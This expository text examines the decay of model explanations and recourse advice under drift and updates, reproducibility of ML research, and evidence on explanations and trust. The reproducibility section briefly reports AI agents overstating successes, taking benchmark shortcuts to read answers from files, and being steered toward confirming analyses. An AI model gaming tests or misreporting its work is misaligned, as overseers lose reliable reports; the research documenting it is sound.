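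For the first question, Ozechi applied the test to the original model in each window. For the second, Ozechi retrained the model on all the data up to each window, then compared the old model's explanations with the new model's.

| Window | Score change, unchanged model | Effect of old explanations on the retrained model, compared with fresh ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.49% | 75% |
| 2 | 3.37% | 72% |
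| 3 | 3.27% | 77% |
| 4 | 3.17% | 72% |

The faithfulness of the unchanged model's explanations fell by 9.1% from the first window to the last. On the retrained models, old explanations had 72% to 77% of the effect of fresh ones. This gap was present from the first window and didn't widen. Even in the last window, the features the old explanations named moved the new model's score about 14 times as far as random features did. An engineer looking for a fault could still use an old explanation as a lead, but it would be a poor basis for telling a customer why the current model blocked a payment.

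The 9.1% fall in the faithfulness score is harder to interpret. In absolute terms, the score fell by about a third of a percentage point. Some of that may not reflect less faithful explanations, because the share of importance that ExIFFI gave to the top five features also fell, from 18% to 17%. Replacing those five should therefore have had less effect even if the explanations were as accurate as before. The fall doesn't look like simple ageing of the model either, because a model trained only on the last window also had a lower faithfulness score there than on the first window. This suggests that the later transactions were harder to explain with five features, whichever model scored them.

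Ozechi concludes that companies should monitor explanations separately, because checking how well a model detects fraud won't reveal that its explanations have got worse. The study doesn't show this happening, because detection also got worse, and by more than the explanations did. The F1 score, which combines how much fraud a model catches with how many false alarms it raises, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Ozechi acknowledges that the results come from one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method. Four windows are also too few to show a long-term trend.

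Monitoring explanations separately may still be worthwhile. *Delta-Audit* (2025) describes research arguing that changes in a model's explanations can be a more sensitive sign of changed behaviour than changes in its inputs and outputs. This works only if the explanations are otherwise stable. *FMMO* (2026) points out that LIME's explanations vary with its random samples, so an engineer who sees them change can't tell whether the cause is drift or chance. SHAP has the same problem, so a bank should treat a change as a warning only if it is larger than SHAP's usual variation between runs.

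### How a small shift can expose an explanation

Ozechi measured an actual shift. Li's theorem, which concerns the worst possible shift, applies to any explanation that simplifies, such as a rule of thumb for predicting what a model will decide.

Suppose a rule of thumb matches the bank's model for every employee but for only half of the self-employed, who make up 2% of applicants. The rule is wrong for just 1% of applicants overall, so it looks very accurate. Then a large local employer closes, many of its staff start businesses, and these newly self-employed people come to make up a fifth of the bank's applicants. This raises the total self-employed share to 21.6%. The rule still fails for half of them, so it is now wrong for 10.8% of applicants, even though neither the rule nor the model has changed.

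Li's theorem puts a floor under this error. It says that

$$L(f_E,\tilde P)-L(f_W,\tilde P)\ \ge\ \lambda\delta-\varepsilon_0$$

where the left side is how much worse the explanation $f_E$ does than the target $f_W$ on the shifted population $\tilde P$. On the right, $\lambda$ is the share of the new population that comes from the influx, $\delta$ is the explanation's extra error within the group it gets wrong, and $\varepsilon_0$ is how far apart the two could have been before the shift. In the example, the floor is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.01, or 9%, and the actual figure is a little higher. Li takes the true pattern in the data as the target, but the arithmetic is the same if the target is the bank's own model.

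The proof is short because the new error is a weighted average of the error on the old population and the error among the new applicants. The result depends on two assumptions, that the explanation is systematically wrong for some group and that the population shifts towards that group. If the extra applicants had been employees, the rule of thumb's error would have fallen. How far the error can rise also depends on how often the rule is wrong for that group. If it were wrong for only one in ten of the self-employed, its error could never exceed 10%, even if every applicant were self-employed.

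The theorem therefore shows only that high average faithfulness now doesn't guarantee high faithfulness later. It doesn't predict that explanations will fail after an ordinary shift, and the modest fall in the fraud study suggests that many will not fail badly. A bank can find out which applicants its explanations get wrong and track whether their numbers grow.

### Advice that expires

Counterfactuals avoid this problem because the bank can check each one exactly, but they can still go out of date when the bank replaces the model.

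Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income minus twice their debt is at least 10, with both in thousands of pounds. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 12 scores 30 − 24 = 6, and the lender refuses her. The lender writes to tell her to cut her debt to 10, which would raise her score to the required 10. She pays off £2,000 and applies again. By then, interest rates have risen, people with debts have defaulted more often, and the retrained model multiplies debt by 2.5 instead of 2.

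| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Income 30, debt 12 (first application) | 6 | 0 |
| Income 30, debt 10 (after following the advice) | 10 | 5 |
| Income 30, debt 8 | 14 | 10 |

She scores 5, so the lender refuses her again. The letter correctly described the old model when she received it, and paying off the debt did help, since she would otherwise have scored 0. But she now has to pay off another £2,000, and she has good reason to doubt the next letter.

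The search for the smallest change makes this kind of failure likely because it leaves the applicant right at the cut-off, where almost any change to her disadvantage will make the advice fail. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Kaivalya Rawal and colleagues in which advice stopped working after lenders and others updated their models for ordinary reasons, such as corrected records, newer data or data from another region.

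### When following the advice changes the next model

König and colleagues study a less obvious cause of failure, the advice itself. In their example, a company uses a model to decide which applicants to interview for a software engineering job. The model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. A rejected applicant might therefore be advised to get a master's degree or publish code more regularly.

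Applicants who follow advice to get a master's degree become better candidates, because the degree teaches them software engineering. GitHub activity, however, is mostly a sign of skill. People can install tools that publish trivial changes every day, which makes them look active without improving their programming. If many applicants do this, activity stops predicting skill in the company's data, and the next model gives it no weight. Applicants who followed advice to be more active then get rejected again, partly because so many others followed it too. König and colleagues call such advice performatively invalid. They define valid advice as advice that still works after retraining, however much of the new data comes from people who acted on it.

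Their condition for lasting advice is that, when two applicants have the same features, knowing which one followed the advice doesn't help the company judge who is qualified. With advice about GitHub activity, knowing this helps a lot, because the applicant who followed the advice probably used a tool.

König and colleagues prove that, if there are no hidden common causes, advice can invalidate itself in only two ways. The advice may be to change an effect of being qualified, such as GitHub activity. Alternatively, the model or the method that produces the advice may use such effects to decide whom to advise and what to recommend.

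The latter problem can spoil even sensible advice. They illustrate this with an invented case. Half of the applicants have a degree, and 55% of those are qualified, so a model with a cut-off of 50% accepts them all. Among people without a degree, GitHub activity perfectly reveals who is qualified, so the model rejects exactly the unqualified ones, who tend to lack drive. They follow its advice to get a degree, which helps, but only about 18% of them become qualified. Once these people make up a fifth of the training data, the qualified share of all degree holders drops to about 43%. The retrained model then rejects everyone with a degree, including those the original model accepted.

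A company could prevent this by leaving GitHub activity out of the model, but that might make the model much less accurate. König and colleagues show that in many simpler situations, for example when hidden influences such as drive just add to a person's qualification, it is enough to recommend changes only to the causes of qualification. Their practical rule is to advise people to do things that make them better qualified.

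They tested the rule in five artificial settings and one based on college admissions, retraining the model on data that included one-third from people who had followed the advice. In the admissions setting, acceptance of those people fell by nearly 80% when the advice came from the standard counterfactual method. It didn't fall in any setting when the advice aimed at real improvement. The difference would probably be smaller in practice, because the researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the standard method always recommended changing an effect.

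The rule also makes things harder for applicants, since earning a master's degree takes far more effort than using a tool that publishes code automatically. And it requires knowledge of causes, which ordinary counterfactuals don't need. In lending, less debt presumably does make a loan easier to repay, so the advice to cut debt to £10,000 follows the rule, but it still failed because interest rates rose. Advice based on causes holds up when applicants' own behaviour changes the model, but it is no more reliable than other advice when the economy changes.

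Even if the model never changes, advice can fail when the number of loans or places is limited. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with four people who apply for two places. The two who are rejected learn that they need a score of 0.51, and both reach it. In the next round they compete with two newcomers, one of whom has a higher score, so only one of the reapplicants gets in. In the paper's simulations, advice to reach the previous round's cut-off worked for only about 40% of the people who followed it fully and reapplied.

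### Models that the provider changes

A bank that trains its own model at least knows when the model changes. Many organisations instead use a language model on a provider's servers, and the provider decides when to update it.

The best-known early evidence comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, who gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. Chance doesn't explain a drop this large. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the researchers found that a single version disagreed with itself only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when they asked again. They also read the March version's written reasoning for eight numbers and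 found it mostly sound.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same problem. The same 2026 paper describes how Kirgis and co-authors tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

The provider could point that name at newer versions. Providers also offer dated names for versions that are supposed to stay the same, and *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) checked whether one did. The study asked models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while changing only the founder's name and university. It sent the same 5,400 requests to GPT-4.1 under the same dated name in September 2025 and again in September 2026. Between the two dates, the advantage of attending an elite university shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the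 advantage of a French name fell from 0.30 to zero.

The nine effects that Facchini measured had changed significantly as a group (p = 0.005). No single change was significant under the strictest correction for testing nine at once, so the evidence is better for a change in the overall pattern than in any one effect. The 2025 responses also contained no record of which model had produced them.

The other three models from 2025 were no longer available in the same way, and their successors behaved differently. DeepSeek's old model was 7 percentage points more likely to fund founders from elite universities, and it gave the elite graduates it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. For its successor, the figures were 33 points and about €9,400. The study measured patterns across thousands of decisions and did not test explanations. But someone who explained the old model by saying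 that an elite degree mainly affects how much a founder receives would be wrong about the new one, where it mainly affects whether the founder is funded.

Customers often can't see such changes. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the model name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten releases in 19 months. All nine providers they reviewed offered dated or numbered versions, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one described in the published safety tests. A provider can also change what customers experience without changing the model, by altering its safety filters, standing instructions or the way it routes requests.

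Outsiders can sometimes detect that something has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it gives to the most likely next words. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compare averages over several. They monitored 189 model services every hour for more than four months. In 14 services from one company, Fireworks, they found nine likely changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year.

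The method works only where the provider reveals these probabilities. Of the services the researchers could reach through one large gateway, 23% did. The method also detects even a single step of extra training, so an alarm doesn't mean that any decision or reason has changed. The bank would have to rerun a set of past applications to find out.

Changing the model has its most serious effect on explanations of decisions the bank has already made. The bank can test a stated reason by rerunning the model on an altered record, but only while the model that made the decision is still available. If a refused applicant complains after six months, the provider may already have replaced that model. The bank can ask the new model why the old one refused her, and it will probably get a fluent answer, but the new model had no part in the decision.

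### Keeping old models, explaining again, and dating advice

To keep past decisions explainable, an organization can archive the model that made them. A bank can do this easily with its own models, but it must also keep everything else that shaped the explanation, such as SHAP's comparison group. Where the law requires the bank to give reasons, the archive lets it check the ones it gave. Hosted models are harder to archive because the provider holds them, but Abraham and Bucknall found that one hosting company, Replicate, keeps old versions available and labels each with a code computed from its contents, so a customer can confirm that a model is identical to the one used before. A bank can also run a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

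A lender can use an archived model to confirm that it refused an applicant because of her debt, but not to work out what she needs to do now, since a different model will make the next decision.

The bank has to produce new explanations to describe the current model. Ozechi recommends doing so after every update wherever people need an accurate account of that model, and the gap between old and new explanations in the fraud study supports this. The bank should also keep the old explanation, because it still describes the earlier decision. But the applicant who has already paid off £2,000 would only learn from a new explanation that she has to pay off £2,000 more.

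Before switching models, the bank could check whether the advice in its refusal letters would still work. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies block an update to a hosted model until it passes tests of safety and performance. The bank could add a test that counts how many of the people it recently refused would still be refused by the new model even if they followed the advice. It would then have time to warn them, although it couldn't delay the update forever if the provider retires the old version.

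The remaining option is to give advice meant to last for a stated period, which requires a safety margin. If the lender had told the applicant to cut her debt to £8,000, she would have passed under both models. Ceccon and colleagues describe earlier work by Sohini Upadhyay and co-authors that finds such advice by preparing for the worst change within set limits. But the applicant must then pay off £4,000 instead of £2,000, and half of that would have been unnecessary if the model had never changed. The lender also has to guess the limits. If debt came to count three times, even £8,000 would be too much.

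Ceccon and colleagues' method learns how high applicants should aim when places are limited, so that the advice stays good for a chosen number of application rounds. In their simulations, the method could make advice work for about 95% of those who followed it and reapplied. But advice that had to last longer was harder to follow, and fewer people managed it. The researchers can't prove that the method will always find good advice, and their simulations mostly left the model unchanged. The method works by moving people who reapply ahead of newcomers, so it can't get more people accepted overall when the number of places is fixed.

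A lender that isn't short of money could take on the risk by promising to apply the old rule to anyone who follows its letter within six months. It would then lend to the applicant even though she scores only 5 under the new model. If the new model weighs debt correctly, some of these loans will go bad, and the lender would have to decide how many it can afford. It would also need to keep the old model running for those six months. If the model is hosted, that depends on the provider. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice before they retire a model, and that no contract guarantees a stable one. In the two cases where the study could check the promise against what happened, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice instead of the promised six.

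## Why machine-learning results are hard to replicate

An archived model lets a bank repeat an old decision, but it doesn't show that the model was as accurate as its makers reported. Suppose the company that sold the bank its loan model published an accuracy of 95%. The bank can try to reproduce that result by running the company's code on the company's data, which should give 95% again. It can also try to replicate the result by gathering new loans, building a model in the same way, and checking whether the accuracy is about the same.

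Rerunning a study's code can reveal missing files or a number that nobody can regenerate. It usually won't reveal a badly designed test, because the same code repeats the same mistake. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) therefore uses a stricter definition of reproducibility, which requires that the code and data be available and that the analysis be correct.

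A wrong accuracy figure undermines explanations too. A loan officer wants the model's reasons because she assumes it has learned something about who repays. If it does no better than guessing on new applicants, a faithful explanation accurately describes a rule that doesn't work. The wrong figure also damages trust based on test results, a kind of trust that doesn't require explanations.

### Data leakage

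Researchers normally test a model on records they kept out of its training. Leakage occurs when the training data includes information from those records, or other information the model won't have in real use.

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 loans, of which only 50 ended in default. A model can learn little from so few defaults, so an analyst puts each one in the data 20 times, which gives her 1,000 records of defaults and 950 of repaid loans. Then she sets aside a random fifth of the records for testing. Almost every default in the test set also has copies in the training set. A model that memorises the defaulters it has seen and accepts everyone else will score 100% on this test, but it won't catch any defaults among new applicants. The analyst would have found this out if she had set aside the test loans before copying the defaults.

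Kapoor and Narayanan describe eight types of leakage. Some are textbook errors, such as having no test set, but others are easier to miss. One study predicted high blood pressure using a feature that recorded whether the patient took drugs for it. Another reported predicting gene mutations in new patients but had the same patients in its training and test data. A study of autism made its test too easy by leaving out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

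Explanations can expose some of these errors. A feature attribution for the blood-pressure model would probably rank the drugs near the top, and a doctor would see the problem at once. An attribution for the loan model would list income and debt, which look like sensible reasons, so it would not reveal the copied loans.

To find out how common leakage is, Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together identified 294 affected papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. The list includes only reviews that found errors, so it doesn't give a rate for science as a whole. The share of papers affected ranges from 18 of 122 in a review of brain imaging to 156 of 171 in a review of predicting court decisions and other legal outcomes.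 Most reviewers read only the papers, not the code, where many errors are hidden. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan call the total a vast underestimate.

Kapoor and Narayanan closely examined research on predicting civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, the decades-old method of adding up weighted features. All four contained leakage. One had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two had wrongly reused a dataset with values already filled in, and the fourth had used features that stood in for the outcome. Readers could not have found any of these errors from the papers alone. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected them, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression.

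This result strengthens Rudin's case for readable models, because the extra accuracy that seemed to justify an opaque model came from a mistake.

### The same prompt, different answers

A result affected by data leakage at least comes out the same each time, but a language model may not give the same answer twice, even when its user has turned off all deliberate randomness. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how far it departs from the most probable one. At a temperature of zero, it always takes the most probable word, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

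The cause is rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. If a computer keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why the order changes. A server handles many people's requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the sums depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the service is. Other customers' requests can therefore slightly alter the model's probabilities for yours. If two words are almost equally probable, this may change which one the model picks, and everything after it may differ as well. When a server processes exactly the same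 batch twice, the results are identical, so the cause is not, as many engineers had thought, that processors working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order.

The company asked Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model with public weights, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 words or word parts. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

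The fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this fix, all 1,000 answers were identical. It is slower, because the fixed order isn't the fastest one for every batch. On a smaller model, producing 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 with a first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

SGLang and vLLM, two programs for running language models, have since adopted this approach, according to *LLM-42* (2026). But one request that needs a repeatable answer can slow down every other request in its batch. In a test with ten ordinary requests already running, adding one such request cut the system's output by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests this may be why people mostly use repeatable mode for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) measured slowdowns of up to 36 times for a single operation, matrix multiplication. It proposes keeping most of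 the ordinary fast routines but padding batches so they always have the same shape.

Neither approach lets an outsider check every provider. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the original fix gives identical results only if the model, software and type of chip all stay the same, and providers use different ones.

How much this variation matters depends on the task. "Queens" and "New York City" are both correct answers for Feynman's birthplace, since Queens is part of the city. For a loan applicant near the cut-off, though, one changed word early in the model's reasoning might lead to a refusal. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) rejects the goal of identical answers and treats variability as essential to how these models work. That goes too far for a bank that has to show a regulator how it reached a decision. But a repeatable answer can hide how close the decision was, which the bank would see if it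 asked the model ten times and got six refusals.

### How often papers reproduce

Outsiders can't rerun even a perfectly repeatable program without the code, the data and the computing power. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) classified 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. A third released code, data and trained models. Another 44% released no trained model, so anyone checking them would have to repeat the training, and 13% released no code.

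Several studies have measured how often replication attempts succeed. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Edward Raff describes trying to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without their original code. For *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) took 36 papers with released code from ICML 2026, another leading conference, and had five people separately rerun the main results, with optional help from AI coding assistants. Salunkhe and colleagues had four AI agents, which are language models that write and run code on their own, try to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, also tested agents, but on papers whose code was already known to work.

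| Attempt | Material available | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Raff, in The Gradient | Paper, without the authors' code | 64% of 255 papers |
| People, in Wang and colleagues | Paper and code | 70% of 1,463 results |
| Best agent, in Salunkhe and colleagues | Code, data and trained model | 41% of 34 papers |
| Best agent, in Salunkhe and colleagues | Code and data | 27% of 33 papers |
| Best agent, in Salunkhe and colleagues | Paper and public data, no code | 15% of 33 papers |
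| Best agent, in Nadgir and colleagues | Code known to work | 100% of 39 tasks |

The 70% is the best recent estimate for work with released code, but it is fairly generous because Wang and colleagues had already dropped papers with unusable code or excessive computing needs. Of the results they tried to reproduce, 12.5% had code that ran but gave numbers incompatible with the published ones. Missing files, software conflicts or faulty code blocked another 12.7%, and 4.4% needed too much computing power or restricted access. Machine learning may not be less reproducible than other sciences. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which researchers could reproduce only 26% of 204 papers from the journal *Science*.

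The agents' low success rates are better evidence about the agents than about the papers. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, and did not have a person attempt the same papers on the same machines. The failed runs used on average only 29% of their computing budget, so most agents gave up early. The agents also overcounted their successes, reporting 128 when the audit confirmed 73. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tested stronger agents on 93 experiments, mostly from physics, chemistry and biology. Experts had already run every experiment successfully, but the best agent fully reproduced only 13.

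The largest replication attempt so far was a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 ICML papers. Abid reported in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that the checkers confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266. They refuted or disputed at least one claim in another 23%, but this figure probably includes false alarms, since independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. In one case, the organisers withdrew a refutation after discovering that the checkers had compared running times in different units.

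These figures are weak evidence about closed models, which outsiders can query but not download. Wang and colleagues dropped four of their 50 sampled papers for depending on such models, which Salunkhe and colleagues also excluded. An outsider who reproduces a closed model's published score still can't tell whether its training data contained the test questions, which would be another form of leakage. The provider may also retire the model before anyone tries to replicate the result. The bank's model is just as closed to a loan applicant, because the bank's records are private and its formula is usually secret.

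### Whether studies of explanations replicate

Some findings about explanations, such as the 2018 conclusions about individual saliency methods, have not held up well. Studies of how people respond to explanations have the added problem that research on people has often failed to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes a large 2015 project that repeated published psychology experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had found statistically significant effects, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large as in the originals.

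One reason is that researchers have many chances to get a significant result by luck. Suppose explanations have no effect on trust, and a researcher measures trust in five unrelated ways. The chance that at least one measure passes the usual 5% test of significance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. To guard against this, researchers can preregister a study, which means publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data. Preregistration has become common in the social sciences, but preregistered studies still need to be repeated.

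In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), an effect on trust found in one sample was much smaller in a later comparison. Participants looked at charts from explanation tools, with and without a description written by a language model, and rated their own understanding and trust. In a sample of 63 people from October 2025, the descriptions raised trust by 0.30, a highly significant result. The researchers then analysed a preregistered sample of 128. When they compared different people with each other, so that having seen the other version couldn't affect anyone's ratings, the effect on understanding was almost as large as in the full sample, but the effect on trust was only 0.095, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.32.

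That interval includes both zero and the earlier 0.30, so the second sample doesn't refute the first, but it leaves the effect on trust in doubt. People who see both versions may guess which one they are supposed to prefer, which would inflate the difference.

Comparing studies is harder still because they use "trust" to mean different things. In a loan-approval experiment, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) asked participants for their opinion of the system, using a questionnaire to rate qualities such as its reliability and predictability. In preregistered experiments with factory workers and radiologists, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) instead measured a form of reliance, the share of the model's correct decisions that people did not overrule. This measure ignores the model's wrong decisions, so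 someone who accepted every decision would get a perfect score.

Of the 90 studies in Atf and Lewis's analysis, 60 measured trust with surveys and questionnaires and 30 with interviews and observation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites Yao Rong and co-authors' survey of user studies, which found inconsistent results on trust, understanding and performance. Some of that inconsistency may come from the measures. People can rate a system more highly and still overrule it just as often, so a study of ratings and a study of behavior can differ and both be right. Even a repeat with the same questionnaire may show people different explanations, because the reason SHAP ranks first can change from run to run.

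### Checklists, fixed test sets and released code

The easiest remedy is a reporting checklist. Kapoor and Narayanan propose one with 21 questions that requires researchers to argue that their model is free of each type of leakage. They conclude that it would have exposed the errors in all four civil-war papers, though they had already found those errors themselves. Lyon (2024) reports that the two later led a group of 19 researchers who published 32 recommended practices. Publishing recommendations doesn't show that errors have become rarer, and researchers can fill in a checklist incorrectly.

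Checklists work better when somebody runs the code. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, tried this on 36 papers at the STAI-X conference. Authors stated, for each table and figure in their own paper, which command would reproduce it, how closely the numbers should match, and what outsiders could not rerun. An AI agent then checked the code, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise. The agent failed to reproduce 85 of the 133 results, but classified 68 of those failures as needing no action from the authors. Outsiders may be unable to rerun a result that depends on private medical records, for example, or on a very long training run.

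The reviewers raised 20 problems in ten papers, including missing code and differences between the code and the paper. The authors fixed or clarified these problems, and the reviewers closed all 20, although some results remained unverified. The authors had a strong incentive to respond because the conference would not publish a paper with open problems. Dong and colleagues also describe a test of an automated assistant that compared checklist answers with papers but ran no code. The assistant gave better evaluations when testers rewrote the authors' explanations, even though the papers hadn't changed.

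A fixed test set held by someone other than the researcher prevents several kinds of leakage. In prediction contests, the organisers keep the test data hidden until the end, so contestants can't train on it or use it to choose features. In ordinary research, the researcher usually has both the training and test data.

But fixed test sets can contain errors. Nadgir and colleagues re-examined CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks that test whether agents can rerun scientific code. They found 15 errors, such as wrong answers in the key, and 20 tasks with shortcuts that let an agent read the answer from an existing file. These problems were discovered only once agents were good enough to take the shortcuts. Developers can also tune their systems to a test that never changes, so Salunkhe and colleagues designed theirs so others can rebuild it every year from new papers.

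Releasing code has the strongest evidence behind it, provided that the code comes with instructions. Wang and colleagues took the 1,029 results that people had reproduced and gave them to four AI models in two forms, as the original code and as a package with repaired code, an installation procedure, a ready-made script for each experiment, and a guide to every unclear choice. The package raised the average success rate from 76.4% to 92.6% and narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 21.6 percentage points to 3.9. The experiment doesn't show whether such packages would make it possible to reproduce the results that people couldn't.

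In other sciences, replication also tends to go better when data and code are accessible. In *ClaroAI-Bench*, an agent tried to reproduce 33 biomedical papers and succeeded with 20. Papers with accessible data and code scored 2.9 times as high as restricted ones. Careful researchers may be more likely to share their work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment by Wang and colleagues. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents worked on social-science papers without the original code, and just over 40% of the statistical estimates produced by the strongest agents exactly matched the originals.

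Agents also make checking faster. In a small randomised experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, people working with an agent reproduced results in less than half the time taken by people working alone, a fifth of whom hadn't finished after three hours. But an agent needs neutral instructions. Alizadeh, Mosleh and Gilardi (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, found that subtle changes to a prompt's wording could push agents to search for an analysis that confirmed the expected result.

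Checkers who only reran the code would miss the copied loans, because the code would produce the same 100% on anyone's computer. The bank could find the mistake by testing the model on loans it made after the training data ended, but it would have to wait until it knew who had repaid.

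## Whether explanations raise trust and improve decisions on average

Suppose the bank's model is right about 80% of the time in tests on new loans, and the bank must decide whether to show loan officers an explanation with each recommendation. Many experiments have compared people who get explanations with people who don't. The results conflict, partly because the experiments measure different things.

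### Four measurements that can disagree

Suppose officers decide 100 past applications for which the bank knows the right answer. The model recommends the right decision for 80 of them and the wrong one for 20. Each decision is yes or no, so an officer who overrides a wrong recommendation makes the right decision. One group of officers sees only the recommendations, and another also sees explanations.

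| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 70 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| **Agreement with the model** | 80% | 94% |
| **Accuracy of the final decisions** | 80% | 82% |
| **Share of wrong recommendations accepted** | 50% | 80% |

A researcher who measures agreement will report that explanations greatly increased the officers' use of the model, while one who measures accuracy will report a small improvement. But in the last row, which measures overreliance, officers with explanations caught only 4 of the model's 20 mistakes, compared with 10 for officers without them. The fourth common measure, stated trust, comes from a questionnaire and isn't in the table. The officers might report more trust, less, or the same.

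Accuracy rose because explanations made the officers accept nearly every recommendation, and most of what they accepted was right. They gained eight correct decisions by accepting more good advice and lost six by accepting more bad advice. If officers kept accepting right and wrong recommendations at the same rates, explanations would improve accuracy only while the model was right more than 75% of the time. If data drift lowered the model's accuracy to 70%, for example, officers would be right about 74% of the time with explanations and about 76% without them.

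Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the general relationship between agreement and accuracy. The final decision is right when a person accepts a right recommendation or overrides a wrong one. If the person can't tell the two apart, the expected accuracy is

$$A\,p+(1-A)(1-p)$$

where $A$ is the share of recommendations the person accepts and $p$ is the model's accuracy. An officer who accepted a random 80 of the 100 recommendations would be right about 68 times. One who accepted a random 94 would be right about 76 times, despite having no more insight into any application. More agreement alone therefore raises accuracy whenever the model is right more than half the time.

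People can also reach the same accuracy whether they accept few of a model's recommendations or most of them. In an invented example, Schoeffer and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation for a model that is right 70% of the time. Both raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one kind, people accept only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the other, they accept 90%, and the 10% they override are all correct.

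To separate these cases, Schoeffer and colleagues score the quality of reliance by where a person's accuracy falls between the worst and best possible for their level of agreement with the model. The score helps, but it doesn't replace a count of the mistakes people catch. With explanations, the loan officers' score rises from 0.50 to 0.67 because 4 of their 6 overrides are right, compared with 10 of 20 before. They override more selectively, but they catch six fewer mistakes.

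Experiments show that how often people accept a model's recommendations can reveal little about how good their decisions are. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 study by Han Liu and co-authors in which people saw recommendations, with explanations, from a model that was right about 67% of the time. With one kind of explanation, people accepted about 85% of the right recommendations and 87% of the wrong ones. Their decisions were right 61.5% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In an experiment by Schoeffer and other co-authors, people accepted more recommendations when the explanation highlighted features relevant to the task, and fewer when it highlighted gendered ones. With either kind of highlighting, they were slightly less accurate than without an explanation.

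### Stated trust

Across 90 studies, Atf and Lewis found a correlation of only about 0.20 between explainability and trust, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring 0.20 gives 0.04, so differences in explainability are associated with only about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract and weak in the body of the paper, and "weak" seems the better description. The results also varied a lot between studies, so a company can't expect its explanations to have the average effect.

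The evidence supports a modest version of the common belief, that people tend to report somewhat more trust in systems that provide explanations. It doesn't show whether people trust better models more, so it can't show that the extra trust was justified. In the loan example, both groups of officers use the same model, so a higher trust rating from the group with explanations couldn't reflect a better model. The higher rating might still be partly reasonable, since the officers without explanations rejected ten correct recommendations. But the rating alone can't show whether the explanations corrected a lack of trust or led officers to trust the model too much.

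Most of these studies used questionnaires that record people's attitude to a system as a whole, but people rely on a system one decision at a time. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that time pressure can make people rely on a system they don't trust, and that confidence in their own judgement can make them overrule a system they trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them.

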